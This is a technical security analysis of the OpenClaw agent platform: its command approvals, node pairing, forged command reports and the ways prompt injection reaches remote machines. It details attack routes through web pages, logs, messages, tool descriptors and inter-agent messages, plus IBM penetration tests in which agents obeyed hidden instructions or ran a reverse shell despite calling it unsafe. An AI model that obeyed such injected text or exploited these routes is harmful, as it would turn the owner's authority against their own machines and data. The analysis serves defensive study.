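Storing a plan is a better fix than adding more comparisons. Under the old procedure, a client sent the command once for approval and again for execution, and OpenClaw had to detect every relevant difference between the two versions. With a stored plan, the client's second version no longer determines what runs. Files on the node can still change, so the node has to check them at the end.

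If a command starts a shell that in turn starts other programs, the plan does not record the identity of every program. The node starts tracking the unrecorded programs only when the approved command arrives, so it cannot detect whether someone replaced one before then. For commands that run on the gateway machine, OpenClaw records the whole chain of external programs before the review. Approval therefore protects less against replaced programs when a command is remote than when it is local, although the owner of the remote machine may be relying on it more.

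The plan also covers at most one script. A test script usually loads libraries, settings and data from other files, and someone who can change those files can alter the result without touching the recorded script. OpenClaw's developers describe the binding as "best-effort" and say it does not model everything an interpreter might load.

OpenClaw cannot run a command under an approval if it cannot identify a single file for that command, as is the case with many package scripts. For these commands, the developers suggest a sandbox, a separate machine, or an explicit `allowlist` or `full` policy. The owner of a build server may need such commands every day. Choosing `full` lets them run but removes approvals for every other command on that machine. Running them on a separate machine keeps approvals in place elsewhere.

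The procedure ensures that the node runs what the person approved. A correct plan can still describe a harmful command, so the person has to judge whether the command is safe.

### Why the default makes most of these checks irrelevant

Under `full` and `off`, OpenClaw does not consult the allowlist, run its separate checks for disguised commands, create an approval request or store a plan for approval. Of the two gates, only the gateway's list of command names still applies, and it either permits `system.run` or blocks it.

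The default appears to have changed during 2026. OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p*, an advisory for versions up to 2026.2.21-2, gives `deny` as the default for node hosts on macOS. By May, OpenClaw's documentation listed full access without prompts as the default for commands outside the sandbox. In September, OpenClaw gave the same default for node hosts specifically.

The six flaws in the table add almost nothing to an attacker's powers over an installation that keeps this default, because anyone who can get a shell command to the node needs no approval to run it. Updating OpenClaw repairs the approval procedure, but the owner benefits only after choosing a policy that uses it. Sonatype and Corgea both correctly note that many default setups fall outside the flaws they describe, but this should not reassure the owner of a node with the current default, because an attacker has no check to bypass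 there.

The default has a practical reason, since an agent that must ask before running unlisted commands cannot finish a job overnight if its owner is asleep and the request expires after half an hour. A narrow allowlist solves this for predictable work, such as running the same tests each night. It works less well for open-ended tasks, because the owner cannot list the commands in advance and tends to permit interpreters that can run anything.

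The internet scans of early 2026 counted visible gateways but did not record approval settings, so they cannot show how many owners have kept the default. Owners can check their own settings with `openclaw approvals get`, which reports the requested policy, the policy on the chosen node and the result of combining them.

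## How a node is enrolled, and what a hostile node can do

Exec approvals protect a node from commands its owner did not intend, but the node also sends output and event reports to the gateway and can offer the agent new tools. Enrolling a machine therefore gives it, and any intruder on it, a way to influence the gateway.

### From device key to removal

OpenClaw's *Node pairing* separates two decisions: whether a machine may connect, and which commands it may offer. When an owner enrols a build server by hand, the procedure runs as follows:

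1. The node software on the build server has a pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one private. The device ID is a fingerprint of the public key, and the node signs the gateway's random value with the private key each time it connects. According to OpenClaw, the preferred signature format also covers the role, the requested permissions and the type of device. The display name is only a label, and changing it does not change the machine's identity.
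2. On its first connection, the build server asks for the `node` role and the gateway creates a pairing request. The node also has to pass the gateway's ordinary login, usually with the shared token or password. The request expires after five minutes if nobody answers it, while the node keeps trying to reconnect.
3. An administrator approves the device. The build server may now connect as a node, but the gateway still blocks all of its commands.
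4. The node reconnects and declares its commands, and the gateway creates a separate request for them, which does not expire. Approving it requires `operator.pairing`, together with `operator.write` for ordinary commands or `operator.admin` for sensitive ones such as `system.run`. If the node later declares more commands, those need a new approval.
5. The gateway has by now given the build server a device token, a lasting credential valid only for that device in that role. The node stores it beside the key and uses both to reconnect.
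6. To end the arrangement, someone runs `openclaw nodes remove` on the gateway. This revokes the node role, drops the approved commands and closes the node's connections. Agent requests from the node that are still waiting will not run, though any that have started may finish.

A device that also has the operator role loses only its node role in step 6. An owner who removes a stolen laptop from the list of nodes could therefore leave it with operator access.

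Commands have needed separate approval since version 2026.3.31. Before that, a paired device could offer every command it declared. Both approvals have had flaws. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026) reports that, before version 2026.2.2, the gateway skipped the device check when a connection included a token, without first validating the token, so a stranger could connect without pairing. OSV's *GHSA-67mf-f936-ppxf* reports that approving a node required only `operator.write` until version 2026.4.8. A client that could send messages but was not supposed to manage devices could therefore approve a node with a shell.

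### What each form of approval proves

OpenClaw offers several ways to avoid the manual steps. They differ in how much information the gateway receives about the new machine and how much it approves at once.

| Method | Default | What it approves | What it proves | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Used when no automatic rule applies | Device and commands, separately | An authorised person accepted the request | An approver who accepts the wrong request, or an administrator's credential |
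| Setup link | Created on request | Device and first command list | The machine had a secret that an administrator issued in the last ten minutes | The link, before anyone has used it |
| SSH verification | On | Device and first command list | The key is in an account that the gateway can already log in to | Control of that account |
| Network range | Off | Device only | The connection came from a listed address | A machine on that network |
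| Local connection | On | Device and, except for browsers, first command list | The connection came from the gateway machine or through an SSH tunnel to it | A program on the gateway machine, or a tunnel to it |

For every method except the setup link, a new machine normally has to pass the gateway's login as well.

Manual approval depends on the information the approver has. OpenClaw's Mac app shows a machine's name, platform, source address and requested access, but the machine chooses its own name. An attacker who has the gateway's password could send a request as "Build Node" while the owner is setting up the real one. To tell the two machines apart, the owner can run `openclaw node identity` on the build server and compare the device ID it prints with the one in the request.

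A setup link contains the gateway's address and a single-use token that lasts ten minutes. It may also contain a fingerprint of the gateway's encryption certificate, which lets the node detect an impostor. The gateway enrols whichever machine uses the link first. If an attacker sees the link in a chat and uses it before the owner does, the attacker's computer becomes a node. The owner's machine then fails to enrol, which serves as a warning. The attacker keeps access after the link expires, because expiry does not remove a device that has already enrolled.

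Early setup codes contained the gateway's shared token or password, according to Vulners, so anyone who found an old code in a chat log or screenshot could recover the lasting credential. The developers replaced these with short-lived codes, but the gateway at first accepted the same code repeatedly while a request was waiting for approval. According to Corgea, a second use could widen the permissions in the pending request, even to `operator.admin`, before the approver had finished. Version 2026.3.13 made the codes single-use, and NVD's *CVE-2026-32987* (2026) is the official record of the flaw. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.5.12* describes another replay flaw that let callers request broader permissions, but scores it only 2.3 out of 10.

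Until version 2026.5.4, non-owners who were allowed to message the agent could issue setup codes through a chat command. OSV's *CVE-2026-32905* (2026) rates this flaw 8.7 and notes that devices enrolled with these codes kept their access until someone removed them by hand.

With SSH verification, the owner doesn't have to give either approval. When a new node connects from a private network address, the gateway logs in to that address over SSH and runs `openclaw node identity`. It approves the request only if the device ID and public key exactly match those in the request. Another machine on the network cannot impersonate the build server, because the gateway would not find the impostor's key on the build server. But an intruder who controls the build server's account can pass the check, since they control both the key and the program that reports it.

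OpenClaw's developers do not accept reports that this default is itself a vulnerability. They argue that the key must already be in the operator's account on a machine the operator controls. The argument works for commands sent from the gateway to the node, because the gateway could have sent those over SSH anyway. It is weaker for traffic in the other direction. Enrolment lets the build server send events and tool descriptions to the gateway, which the gateway's SSH access does not, and no one has to approve this.

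Approval by network range proves less, since any compromised machine at a listed address qualifies. OpenClaw compensates by still requiring someone to approve the node's command list. Until then, the agent cannot use the new machine's shell. But an attacker who has enrolled their own computer wants to send messages to the gateway, and does not need the agent to run commands on that computer. The advisories for the two node-to-gateway flaws below list a paired node as a condition, but not approved commands.

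The local approval rule let ClawJacked silently pair a hostile web page, although it now excludes most browser connections. OpenClaw also has an experimental method in which the owner compares a six-digit code and approves a signed description of the node's name, platform and commands. This ties the approval more closely to one machine than approving a name in a list does, but the owner still has to judge whether that machine is trustworthy.

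### Credentials on a node that open the gateway

An intruder on a node can get into the gateway without exploiting any flaw in OpenClaw if the owner has left the gateway's shared token or password on that machine. According to OpenClaw, the node software looks for this secret in the machine's environment and configuration. The gateway also accepts it from operators, so an intruder who finds it on the build server gets full default permissions on several HTTP interfaces. A setup link avoids this, because the machine enrols with the temporary token and then uses its own device token.

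A firewall rule can't easily separate operator traffic from node traffic because, according to OpenClaw, both use the same connection protocol. A route that admits the build server's node traffic therefore also lets an intruder on that machine try an operator login.

SSH tunnels create a similar problem. A build server that reaches a loopback gateway through a tunnel holds a login key for the gateway machine. Unless the owner has restricted that key to forwarding connections, an intruder on the build server can use it to open a shell on the gateway machine. Even with a restricted key, the tunnelled connection looks local, and by default the gateway silently approves new devices, roles and wider permissions for trusted local connections. The intruder may therefore be able to turn a node login into an operator login. OpenClaw owners who use restricted keys can turn off this automatic approval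 with `autoApproveLocal: false`.

Phones pose less risk because the built-in setup code gives them only a limited operator token alongside their node token. The operator token lets a phone read secrets in the voice configuration, but not approve devices or act as an administrator.

### How a node could start an unrestricted agent run

Nodes have a legitimate reason to start work on the gateway, for example when a phone passes on something its owner has said. They do this by sending a `node.event` message. One type of event, `agent.request`, is a request for the gateway to start an agent run.

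OSV's *GHSA-gjm7-hw8f-73rq* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-41378, reports that in versions up to 2026.3.28, a node could call only a small set of gateway methods directly, but an agent run that it started had much broader access to the gateway's tools. The gateway checked that the sender was a paired node but not whether the node was entitled to use those tools through the agent.

An attacker therefore needed to control one paired node, either by breaking into an enrolled machine or by enrolling their own. They could then send an agent request that made the gateway machine run a shell command. VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-41378* (2026) describes this as remote code execution on the gateway that needed no action from the owner.

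An attacker who runs commands as the gateway's account can use the gateway's connections to other nodes. If those nodes keep the default policy, they run approved shell commands without asking anyone, so the attacker needs no further flaw. The agent run might also have reached another node directly, through an `exec` call with `host=node`. Neither record reports a test of reaching other nodes. CVE-2026-41378 is a clear example of a return edge from a node to the gateway.

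OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw high and called a critical rating "overstated" because the attacker already needed a trusted node. That fairly describes how hard the attack was to begin, but it leaves out what the attacker could reach afterwards. OSV lists scores of 8.8 under the older version of the scoring system and 8.7 under the newer one. VulnCheck gives 8.8 and 7.7, with the second score lower because VulnCheck judged that the attack depends on particular conditions. All four scores are based on counting the gateway and its other nodes as one system.

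Since version 2026.3.31, runs that a node starts have had access to fewer tools. The developers labelled this a breaking change because some automations had relied on the wider access. The same release introduced the separate approval of a node's commands, which limits what the gateway may ask the node to do. That approval alone would not have fixed CVE-2026-41378, because in that attack the node sent requests to the gateway.

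### How a node could forge the report of a finished command

A node can also send events about the commands it runs. When a command ends, the node sends `exec.finished` with the exit code, the output and a conversation identifier. The gateway may add the report to that conversation and wake the agent to deal with it.

CVE-2026-53816 let a node send such a report for a command that the gateway had never authorised. According to Corgea, affected versions did not adequately check that an event came from a genuine `system.run` request. The attacker needed control of a paired node and a target session that could process these events. They could then supply a false result and steer the session into a part of the program with capabilities that a node should not have had. The developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.18. About seven weeks earlier, in March, they had restricted agent runs from nodes,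 but the gateway still accepted these events without an adequate check.

The route to other nodes was less direct than with CVE-2026-41378. The advisory does not claim that a forged event ran code on the gateway. To get a command run, an attacker would probably have needed a session with shell tools and a model that responded to the false report by using them. The command could then have gone to the gateway machine or another node.

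NVD's *CVE-2026-53816* (2026) lists VulnCheck's score of 8.6, while Corgea scores the flaw at 7.2. VulnCheck rated the privileges an attacker needs as high for this flaw but low for CVE-2026-41378, although both attacks start from a paired node.

According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol session bootstrap and events*, the gateway now compares each report with its own record of the commands it has sent. The node, connection and run ID must match, and so must the conversation if the command belonged to one. A matching `exec.finished` report uses up the record, so the node cannot then send another report for the same command. As an exception for older Mac clients, the gateway accepts a report with a missing or wrong run ID when only one command could fit.

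This check establishes that the gateway sent the command to that node, but not that the node ran it. A hostile build server could receive a request to run the tests, do nothing, and report that they all passed. The gateway cannot independently observe the other machine, so it has to rely on the output and exit code that the node reports. If the agent deploys software whenever the tests pass, one false report could be enough to release a compromised version.

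### Tools and skills that a node publishes

A node can offer the agent tools as well as results. Many of these tools come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol for making tools available to language models. The node sends the gateway a descriptor for each tool, and the tool then appears to the agent as a normal plugin tool. By default, the gateway trusts a paired node's descriptors if each one uses a command the owner has approved.

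That condition is weaker than it sounds, because the owner approves only the name of the relay command, not the tools behind it. According to OpenClaw's *Node-hosted MCP servers and skills*, all MCP tools use one command family, `mcp.tools.call.v1`, which current nodes declare during their first pairing even if they have no MCP server. Once the owner has approved it, someone at the node machine can add, remove or replace servers without asking again.

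Suppose the build server offers a tool that searches its documentation. An intruder could rewrite the tool's descriptor to instruct the model to include project passwords in every search. The tool call runs on the node, so the descriptor does not execute anything on the gateway. But the model reads the descriptor while working for the owner, and anything it puts in the search goes to the node, which the intruder controls.

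An attacker can also act from outside the node. A node can connect to an MCP server elsewhere on the network, and it passes on changes to that server's tool list at runtime. An owner who pairs a node therefore also relies on whoever runs those servers.

A node's initial pairing also covers the skills it publishes. Later changes to those skills need no further approval, although the node software must restart before it publishes them. A skill appears to an agent only if the node has an approved shell and the agent's policy permits commands there. This condition protects owners who use a node only for its camera or location, but not those who connected a build server for its shell.

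One practical reason to trust these descriptions is that developers change their tools often, and people asked to approve every edited description would soon do so without checking. OpenClaw instead offers two switches on the gateway. Setting `gateway.nodes.pluginTools.enabled: false` makes it ignore tools from all nodes, and `gateway.nodes.allowSkills: false` does the same for skills. Both settings also affect nodes that the owner has good reason to trust.

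### Copying a node's key

OpenClaw stores a node's private key and tokens in one database file, `state/openclaw.sqlite`, in its folder on the node machine. An intruder who can read the node account's files can copy the key and tokens and impersonate the node from another computer that can reach the gateway. The copies stay valid even after the original machine is cleaned, until someone removes the node or revokes its token on the gateway.

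Removing a node protects against a stolen device token, but not necessarily against a stolen key. Following OpenClaw's instructions for pairing a removed node again clears the old token but keeps the same key. An intruder who copied both that key and the gateway's shared password from the machine could probably reconnect as the node once the owner approved the key again. An owner who suspects theft would need to change the shared password and give the machine a new key.

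Automatic approval can also undo a removal. According to OpenClaw, a network-range rule can approve a removed device again when it reconnects. SSH verification probably has the same effect. Removing a node deletes its record if it had no other role, so the node's next request looks new and the intruder's machine can pass the same check again. This would also restore the node's first command list. The experimental six-digit method avoids this by requiring manual approval for any key whose pairing the owner has removed.

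### Evidence from real infections

Infostealers, malware that collects passwords and other secrets, have already taken OpenClaw keys from at least one computer. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks this malware, found `openclaw.json`, which contains the gateway token, and `device.json`, which contains the device's private key, among one victim's stolen files. The malware had also copied the agent's personality file and its memory of the owner's activities.

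The malware collected the agent's files in a broad search for certain file types and folder names, so the thief may not have been looking for OpenClaw. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer that criminals have used since 2018. OpenClaw has since moved its keys from `device.json` into the database, but malware that copies the whole `.openclaw` folder would still take them.

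Hudson Rock says a thief could use these files to, among other things, connect to the gateway if its port was open and sign messages as the victim's device. It does not report that anyone did either. Its stronger claim, a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity, came from the company's own AI system. The files included a gateway token and the agent's memory, which suggests that the infected computer ran the gateway itself. The case shows that ordinary malware can collect the credentials a node depends on, but it is not an example of an intruder moving from a node to a gateway.

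Trend Micro found an infostealer that spread through malicious OpenClaw skills. On a Mac, it collected the user's password, documents, and the passwords and private keys in Apple's keychain. The victim had to ignore several warnings and enter their password in a fake dialogue box, although many OpenClaw users might already have granted one of the permissions it requested. An attacker could plausibly use the same method to take over a machine that is also a node. Trend Micro reported theft from the Mac but no onward attack on a gateway.

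No public report appears to confirm a real attack from a node to a gateway. CISA's entry for CVE-2026-41378, dated 29 April 2026, lists its exploitation as "none", but that entry appeared one day after the official record of the flaw, so it does not rule out later attacks. Such an attack would also be hard to spot, because the malicious request would arrive over an authenticated connection from a machine the owner had enrolled.

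## How injected text reaches remote machines through the agent

An attacker with no credentials and no control of the owner's machines can get a command to a node by writing text that the agent will read. If the model follows the text, it produces an ordinary tool call, which the gateway relays to the node with the operator's authority.

This makes the agent a confused deputy, a trusted program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. The gateway was also a confused deputy in CVE-2026-28466, the forged-approval flaw, but the developers could fix it by stripping out the forged fields. The agent's weakness is harder to fix because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text.

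### The checks an injected command passes

Suppose an owner asks the agent to summarise a supplier's web page, and hidden text on the page directs the model to run a program on "Build Node". The model has to name the node in its tool call, unless the owner already sends commands there by default. This is how the checks apply to the request under OpenClaw's default settings, once the owner has approved the node's shell:

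| Check | What it examines | Why the command passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway login | The client's credential | No new client connects |
| Operator scopes | What the client may do | The owner started the conversation |
| Pairing | The node's key and token | The node is the machine the owner enrolled |
| Gateway's command list | The command's name | The list permits `system.run` |
| Exec approvals | The node's policy | `full` and `off` let any command run |
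| Match between reports and commands | Whether the gateway sent the command | The gateway did send it |

Every check works as designed, but none examines who wrote the text that led to the call. For this reason, Suwansathit and colleagues add a "context manipulation" stage to the usual sequence of an intrusion. The attacker acts before any policy applies, so the policy code receives a legitimate tool call.

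A policy rule that blocks `exec` blocks it whatever prompted the call, so the claim that an injected model may invoke a tool that policy would have denied is too strong. A narrow allowlist on the node would also stop an unlisted program, and a confirmation prompt would give the owner a chance to notice a command they had not asked for.

### Where outside text enters the prompt

Web pages, emails and shared documents are the obvious sources of injected text. OpenClaw wraps text from the web in a marker that labels it untrusted, but other outside text has reached the model without a label, or with more authority than it should have had.

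In OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.2, the topic or description of a Slack channel could become part of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model gives the most weight. The title of OSV's *OpenClaw has Remote Code Execution via System Prompt Injection* (2026) implies that an attacker could run code on the machine, but in the description OSV claims only that the flaw increased the opportunities for injection. Suwansathit and colleagues found similar flaws in how OpenClaw handled file paths and the names of linked resources.

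Until version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw had the same problem with shared contacts and locations. Yohann Sillam of the security company Imperva found that it inserted them directly into the prompt without marking them as untrusted (The Hacker News, 2026). According to Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, the victim would see nothing unusual. The Hacker News also describes a phishing test by Varonis that exposed a weakness no update can remove. The remedy is to limit what the agent can do on its own.

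Nodes can supply hostile text too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM, 2026) points out that a photo from a phone node may contain instructions. A sign in front of one node's camera could therefore lead to a command on another node.

By mid-April 2026, Suwansathit and colleagues had counted 11 advisories about the model's context, 2.3% of the total. The share is probably small in part because OpenClaw's developers do not treat injection alone as a vulnerability.

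### Log entries written by strangers

The security company Eye Security found a way for strangers to leave text where the agent might later read it. Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes an attack with two preconditions: the attacker can reach the gateway's port, and the owner later asks the agent to troubleshoot the installation. It would proceed as follows:

1. The attacker opens a WebSocket connection and puts instructions in the `Origin` or `User-Agent` header, which normally identify the website and the program making the connection.
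2. The connection closes before the attacker has logged in. The gateway records the closure in its log and copies in both headers, unfiltered. Eye Security could insert almost 14,800 characters this way.
3. The owner asks the agent to find a fault, and the agent reads the log. The attacker's text is now part of the model's context.

A strong password would not have helped, because the gateway wrote these entries even for connections that never logged in. Keeping the gateway on loopback would have helped more here than it did against the browser attacks, because a browser fills in both headers itself and a hostile web page could not have put long instructions in them.

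Eye Security tried the attack on its own installation and could not make it work reliably. When the researchers asked their agent to debug the system, it read the planted text and warned them of a possible injection. They did not run a command through the log or test a node. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22438* (2026) rates the flaw 3.1 out of 10, which fits that result. But an attacker could have left many differently worded entries and waited for the agent to read one of them.

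OpenClaw's developers fixed the logging in version 2026.2.13, which The Hacker News dates to 14 February. Eye Security had recommended cleaning and shortening the headers and keeping raw logs away from agents. The last recommendation applies most broadly, because other programs' logs also contain text from strangers.

### From a WhatsApp message to the gateway machine

In July 2026, OpenClaw's developers published advisories for three flaws found by the security researcher Chinmohan Nayak. The Hacker News reports his claim that an outsider could use them to run code on the host through a WhatsApp message. To judge from the recommended precautions, the attacker needed an agent that accepted their messages and had `exec` available in that channel. Secure Blink gives the order of the steps:

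1. The model processes the message and starts a command with environment variables of the attacker's choice. OpenClaw filtered dangerous variables out of host commands, but some got through. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62199* (2026), which probably covers this flaw, specifies variables that interpreters read when they start.
2. The agent performs an operation with Git, the version-control program. One of Git's ways of fetching a repository can start another program, and OpenClaw's filter did not block it. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-62200* appears to be the matching record.
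3. The attacker gets out of the sandbox through a shared folder. OpenClaw refused to share folders that held SSH keys or cloud credentials with a container, but it allowed the parent folders that contained them. One such parent also held the socket that controls Docker, which gives a program inside the container control of the host.

The first two flaws score 8.8 out of 10 and the third 8.4. Version 2026.6.6 fixes all of them.

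The first two flaws concern commands that already run on the host, and the third concerns commands inside a container, so they may be alternative routes to the host rather than three steps that every attack needs. The flaws mattered most to owners who had restricted their agents, because the default settings already let an injected message run shell commands on the gateway machine.

OpenClaw's developers responded that the effect depends on the configuration and on "whether lower-trust input can reach that path". This is compatible with Nayak's claim, because a WhatsApp message is lower-trust input if the owner lets strangers write to the agent.

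Neither account mentions a node. But the host is normally the gateway machine, so an attacker who reached it could have used the gateway's connections to its nodes. The SSH keys in the shared folders might also have given access to other machines.

### Two penetration tests at IBM Research

In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues tested two proprietary agent products, neither of which used OpenClaw or its nodes. Their results show how far an attacker can get beyond the first machine after getting a shell through an agent.

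The first product helped developers fix bugs reported as issues on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The attacker needed only permission to open an issue, and the project's owner then had to tag it for the assistant. The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker wrote instructions into the issue and used formatting to hide them from human readers. The assistant processed the raw text, which still contained them.
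2. The owner tagged the issue, and the assistant followed the instructions with its terminal tool. The tool permitted only listed commands, but some of those had little-known options that start other programs.
3. The researchers used one to open a shell that connected from the assistant's container to a server outside.
4. From the container they could reach internal storage with copies of the repositories of projects that used the assistant, beyond the one they had started from.

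The owner could not have given informed consent to instructions that the page did not display, although the development team had argued that an owner who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". Monitoring did not flag the activity because the traffic came from a trusted internal service. An injected command on an OpenClaw node would likewise come from the owner's gateway.

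The assistant also posted detailed comments when an injection failed, so attackers could test and refine the injected text on their own project before using it on a valuable one.

In the second test, the attacker was a legitimate user of a platform for building agents, so the test does not show outside text taking control. The platform offered a Python interpreter and a tool builder, both of which ran code on its servers. When the researchers asked for a program that would open a shell to an outside machine, the model called it potentially unsafe but wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder also had a debugging page that ran code without involving the model.

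The container did not restrict outgoing connections. It held certificates, the addresses of internal services, and data from earlier sessions. Eykholt and colleagues say an attacker could have used these to move further into the network, but they do not report doing so.

The team also reviewed OpenClaw's defences as of February 2026. They list a container sandbox and an allowlist for the agent's tools, but only pairing for nodes, which does nothing to contain a command once the gateway has sent it.

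### How close the public cases come to a node

None of these cases shows injected text causing a command to run on a paired node. Two other research teams attacked OpenClaw in ways that gave an outsider lasting control of the agent, which is the step before running a command on a node.

The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem* describes how the company Zenity Labs hid instructions in a document. When the agent processed the document, it added the researchers' Telegram bot, and they could then send the agent commands directly. They also created a scheduled job that rewrote the agent's personality file every two minutes, so removing the bot would not have ended their control. Finally, they installed conventional remote-control malware on the machine. The attack worked with several models, including GPT-5.2. MITRE records a similar demonstration from 3 February 2026, in which the company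 HiddenLayer used a web page to turn an agent into a channel for an attacker's commands.

Two published flaws did involve a remote machine:

- CVE-2026-42434, the routing flaw, let a sandboxed agent send its commands to a node. CraftedSignal's *CVE-2026-42434* classes it as a sandbox escape. It would have given injected text a way out of the container, but the published records do not describe a test with injected text.
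- Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28769* describes how the name of an iMessage attachment could run a command on another machine, the one from which OpenClaw copied attachments. An outsider's text did reach a remote shell there, but through faulty code that handled the file name, without the model having to obey anything. The machine was also not a node. Version 2026.3.13 rejects such names.

An attacker who controls what the agent does can have it name a node in an `exec` call. This last step is a normal use of the product, so it does not need another flaw.

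### How one agent can influence another

Owners who run several agents on one gateway may give only one of them access to nodes. Suppose a "mail" agent reads incoming email and has no shell, while a "build" agent runs commands on the build server. Instructions injected into an email cannot make the mail agent run a command, but they may make it send a message to the build agent.

According to OpenClaw, its session tools by default let an unsandboxed agent read and message the sessions of every agent on the gateway. If injected text makes a mail agent message a build agent, the mail agent's tool policy can permit the message and the build agent's policy can permit the command that follows. No single policy covers the combination, so the attacker gains the access of the most powerful agent that will act on the message.

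Until version 2026.2.13, OpenClaw stored a message sent with `sessions_send` under the role `user`, exactly like a message from a person, so the receiving agent could not tell who had written it. CIRCL's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026), a copy of advisory GHSA-w5c7-9qqw-6645, describes this as "confused-deputy style" confusion about where an instruction came from.

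The fix attaches a record of origin to each message and adds a visible note, "Inter-session message", to what the model reads. The role is still `user`, because OpenClaw has to remain compatible with model providers. Other parts of OpenClaw can now check the origin before they treat a message as a person's instruction. The note is only a hint to the model, so the build agent may still act on the text, especially if it normally takes work from the mail agent.

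Other services send events to the gateway through addresses called hooks. GitLab's *OpenClaw Hook Session Key Override Enables Targeted Cross-Session Routing* (2026) reports that anyone with a hook's token could choose which session received a message. They could therefore have picked a session with access to a node.

OSV's February 2026 advisory, *OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback*, reports that the session tools could access more sessions than some operators intended. GitLab notes that this has little practical effect on single-agent installations. OpenClaw added controls, but by default the tools can again access every session on the gateway.

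If an owner sandboxes only the mail agent, that agent is limited to sessions it started, so it can't send instructions directly to the build agent. But unsandboxed agents can still read its transcripts. If the build agent searches old conversations for a delivery date, it could find the injected email and follow its instructions.

### How often injection succeeds

The 2026 figures are high, but they are too loosely reported to give a dependable rate. Developer Lucas Valbuena tested OpenClaw early in the year with ZeroLeaks, a tool that tries to extract an agent's instructions and inject new ones. The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* reports that 91% of the injections succeeded with Gemini 3 Pro. It also gives an overall score out of 100 for each of three models, where a higher score is safer:

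| Model | Overall score | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 91% |
| Codex 5.1 Max | 4 | Not reported |
| Opus 4.5 | 39 | Not reported |

The Decoder does not say how many attempts the 91% success rate is based on. It could come from as few as 10 successes in 11 attempts, which would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 59% to almost 100%. The article also does not say how many successful injections led to a tool call. It ties the 91% to Gemini 3 Pro alone, but The Decoder's later report attributes it to "common language models".

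More recently, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher asked Anthropic's coding agent to summarise a web page and got it to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time. "Up to" means 80% was the attacker's best result, not an average. The precision of that figure depends on the number of trials. Getting 8 successes in 10 would fit a true rate between 44% and 97%, while 80 in 100 would narrow the range to between 71% and 87%. Anthropic responded that the agent was working as designed.

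Eye Security's failed attempts suggest the opposite, but they covered only one installation and one type of text. The tests differ in model, wording and definition of success, so they cannot show whether OpenClaw resists injection better or worse than Claude Code.

A low success rate gives limited protection when an attacker can try again with little effort. Suppose the agent reads half of an attacker's emails and the model obeys one in ten of those it reads, so each email has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repeated copies of the same text are unlikely to be independent, but an attacker can vary the wording, which the IBM team's target made easy. Under OpenClaw's default policy, no further check lowers the figure once the model obeys an instruction that names a connected node with an approved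 shell.

### Expecting manipulation and closing the reports

OpenClaw's developers tell owners to assume the model can be manipulated and to design for a "limited blast radius". They also close reports that show only injection, which is consistent with this advice. If manipulation is always possible, another example of it gives the developers nothing specific to fix, and accepting such reports would mean accepting one for every email that manipulates the model.

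In practice, OpenClaw's developers have fixed more flaws than the rule suggests they would. They fixed the handling of Slack descriptions, shared contacts, log entries and messages between sessions, although none of those flaws required a stolen login or a broken sandbox. In each case, OpenClaw's code had passed outside text to the model without properly marking it as untrusted. The developers can be certain of correcting the marking, but they cannot guarantee that the model will ignore text that is correctly marked.

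The developers accepted the attachment flaw as a vulnerability because a message from outside reached a command on another machine. If the same message had led the model to run the same command on a node, the damage would have been identical, but they would have closed the report as long as the owner's settings allowed the command.

The developers' position is weaker on defaults. By default, shell commands run without an approval prompt, the main agent is not sandboxed, and session tools can reach every other agent. These settings enlarge the blast radius that owners are supposed to limit, and an owner has to change several of them before the installation matches the developers' advice.

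Microsoft's security researchers, quoted in The Hacker News, recommend treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and running it only on an isolated machine without sensitive data. But if the owner puts the gateway on an isolated virtual machine and then pairs their everyday laptop as a node, injected text can make the agent access the laptop's files through the approved connection.

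## The same weaknesses in other agent platforms and in remote administration tools

In 2026, researchers published flaws in PraisonAI, Ruflo, Paperclip and AutoGen Studio that, like similar flaws in OpenClaw, could let outsiders into the control plane. None of these cases involved paired machines like OpenClaw's nodes, so an attacker who took over the control plane mainly gained the server it ran on, its agents and their credentials. Older remote administration tools better show how far a compromise spreads from a central system to other machines, because criminals have attacked some of them on a large scale.

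### Two services with no login

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for running teams of agents. Its gateway receives messages over WebSocket and passes them to agents that have tools. According to GitHub's advisory for CVE-2026-34952, *PraisonAI Has Missing Authentication in WebSocket Gateway* (2026), the gateway accepted every connection without authentication. Anyone who could reach it could list the agents and send them messages that made them read files, call outside services or use other tools.

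PraisonAI had a setting for a gateway token, `auth_token`, but the code that handled connections never checked it, so setting a token added no protection. The developers fixed this in version 4.5.97. The advisory's suggested fix checks tokens only when the owner has set one, so by itself it would leave a gateway without a token open. MITRE's *PraisonAI* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.1 and shows CISA's rating of 6 April as "poc", for a public proof of concept.

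On 11 May 2026, GitHub published an advisory for another part of PraisonAI, an older API server with authentication disabled in its code. The April fix had not covered this server, much as OpenClaw's proxy fix had missed the BlueBubbles handler. In *CVE-2026-44338*, Clark (2026) reports that a scanner requested the unprotected list of agents 3 hours and 44 minutes after the advisory appeared. Clark's employer, the security company Sysdig, measures such delays with sensors at several cloud providers.

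The scanner only read the list and never called the endpoint that starts the agents, although Clark calls this exploitation. That endpoint ignored the caller's message and ran whatever workflow the owner had configured. An attacker could therefore have run up the owner's bill with a model provider or repeated the workflow's actions, but could not have chosen a command. Version 4.6.34 fixed the flaw.

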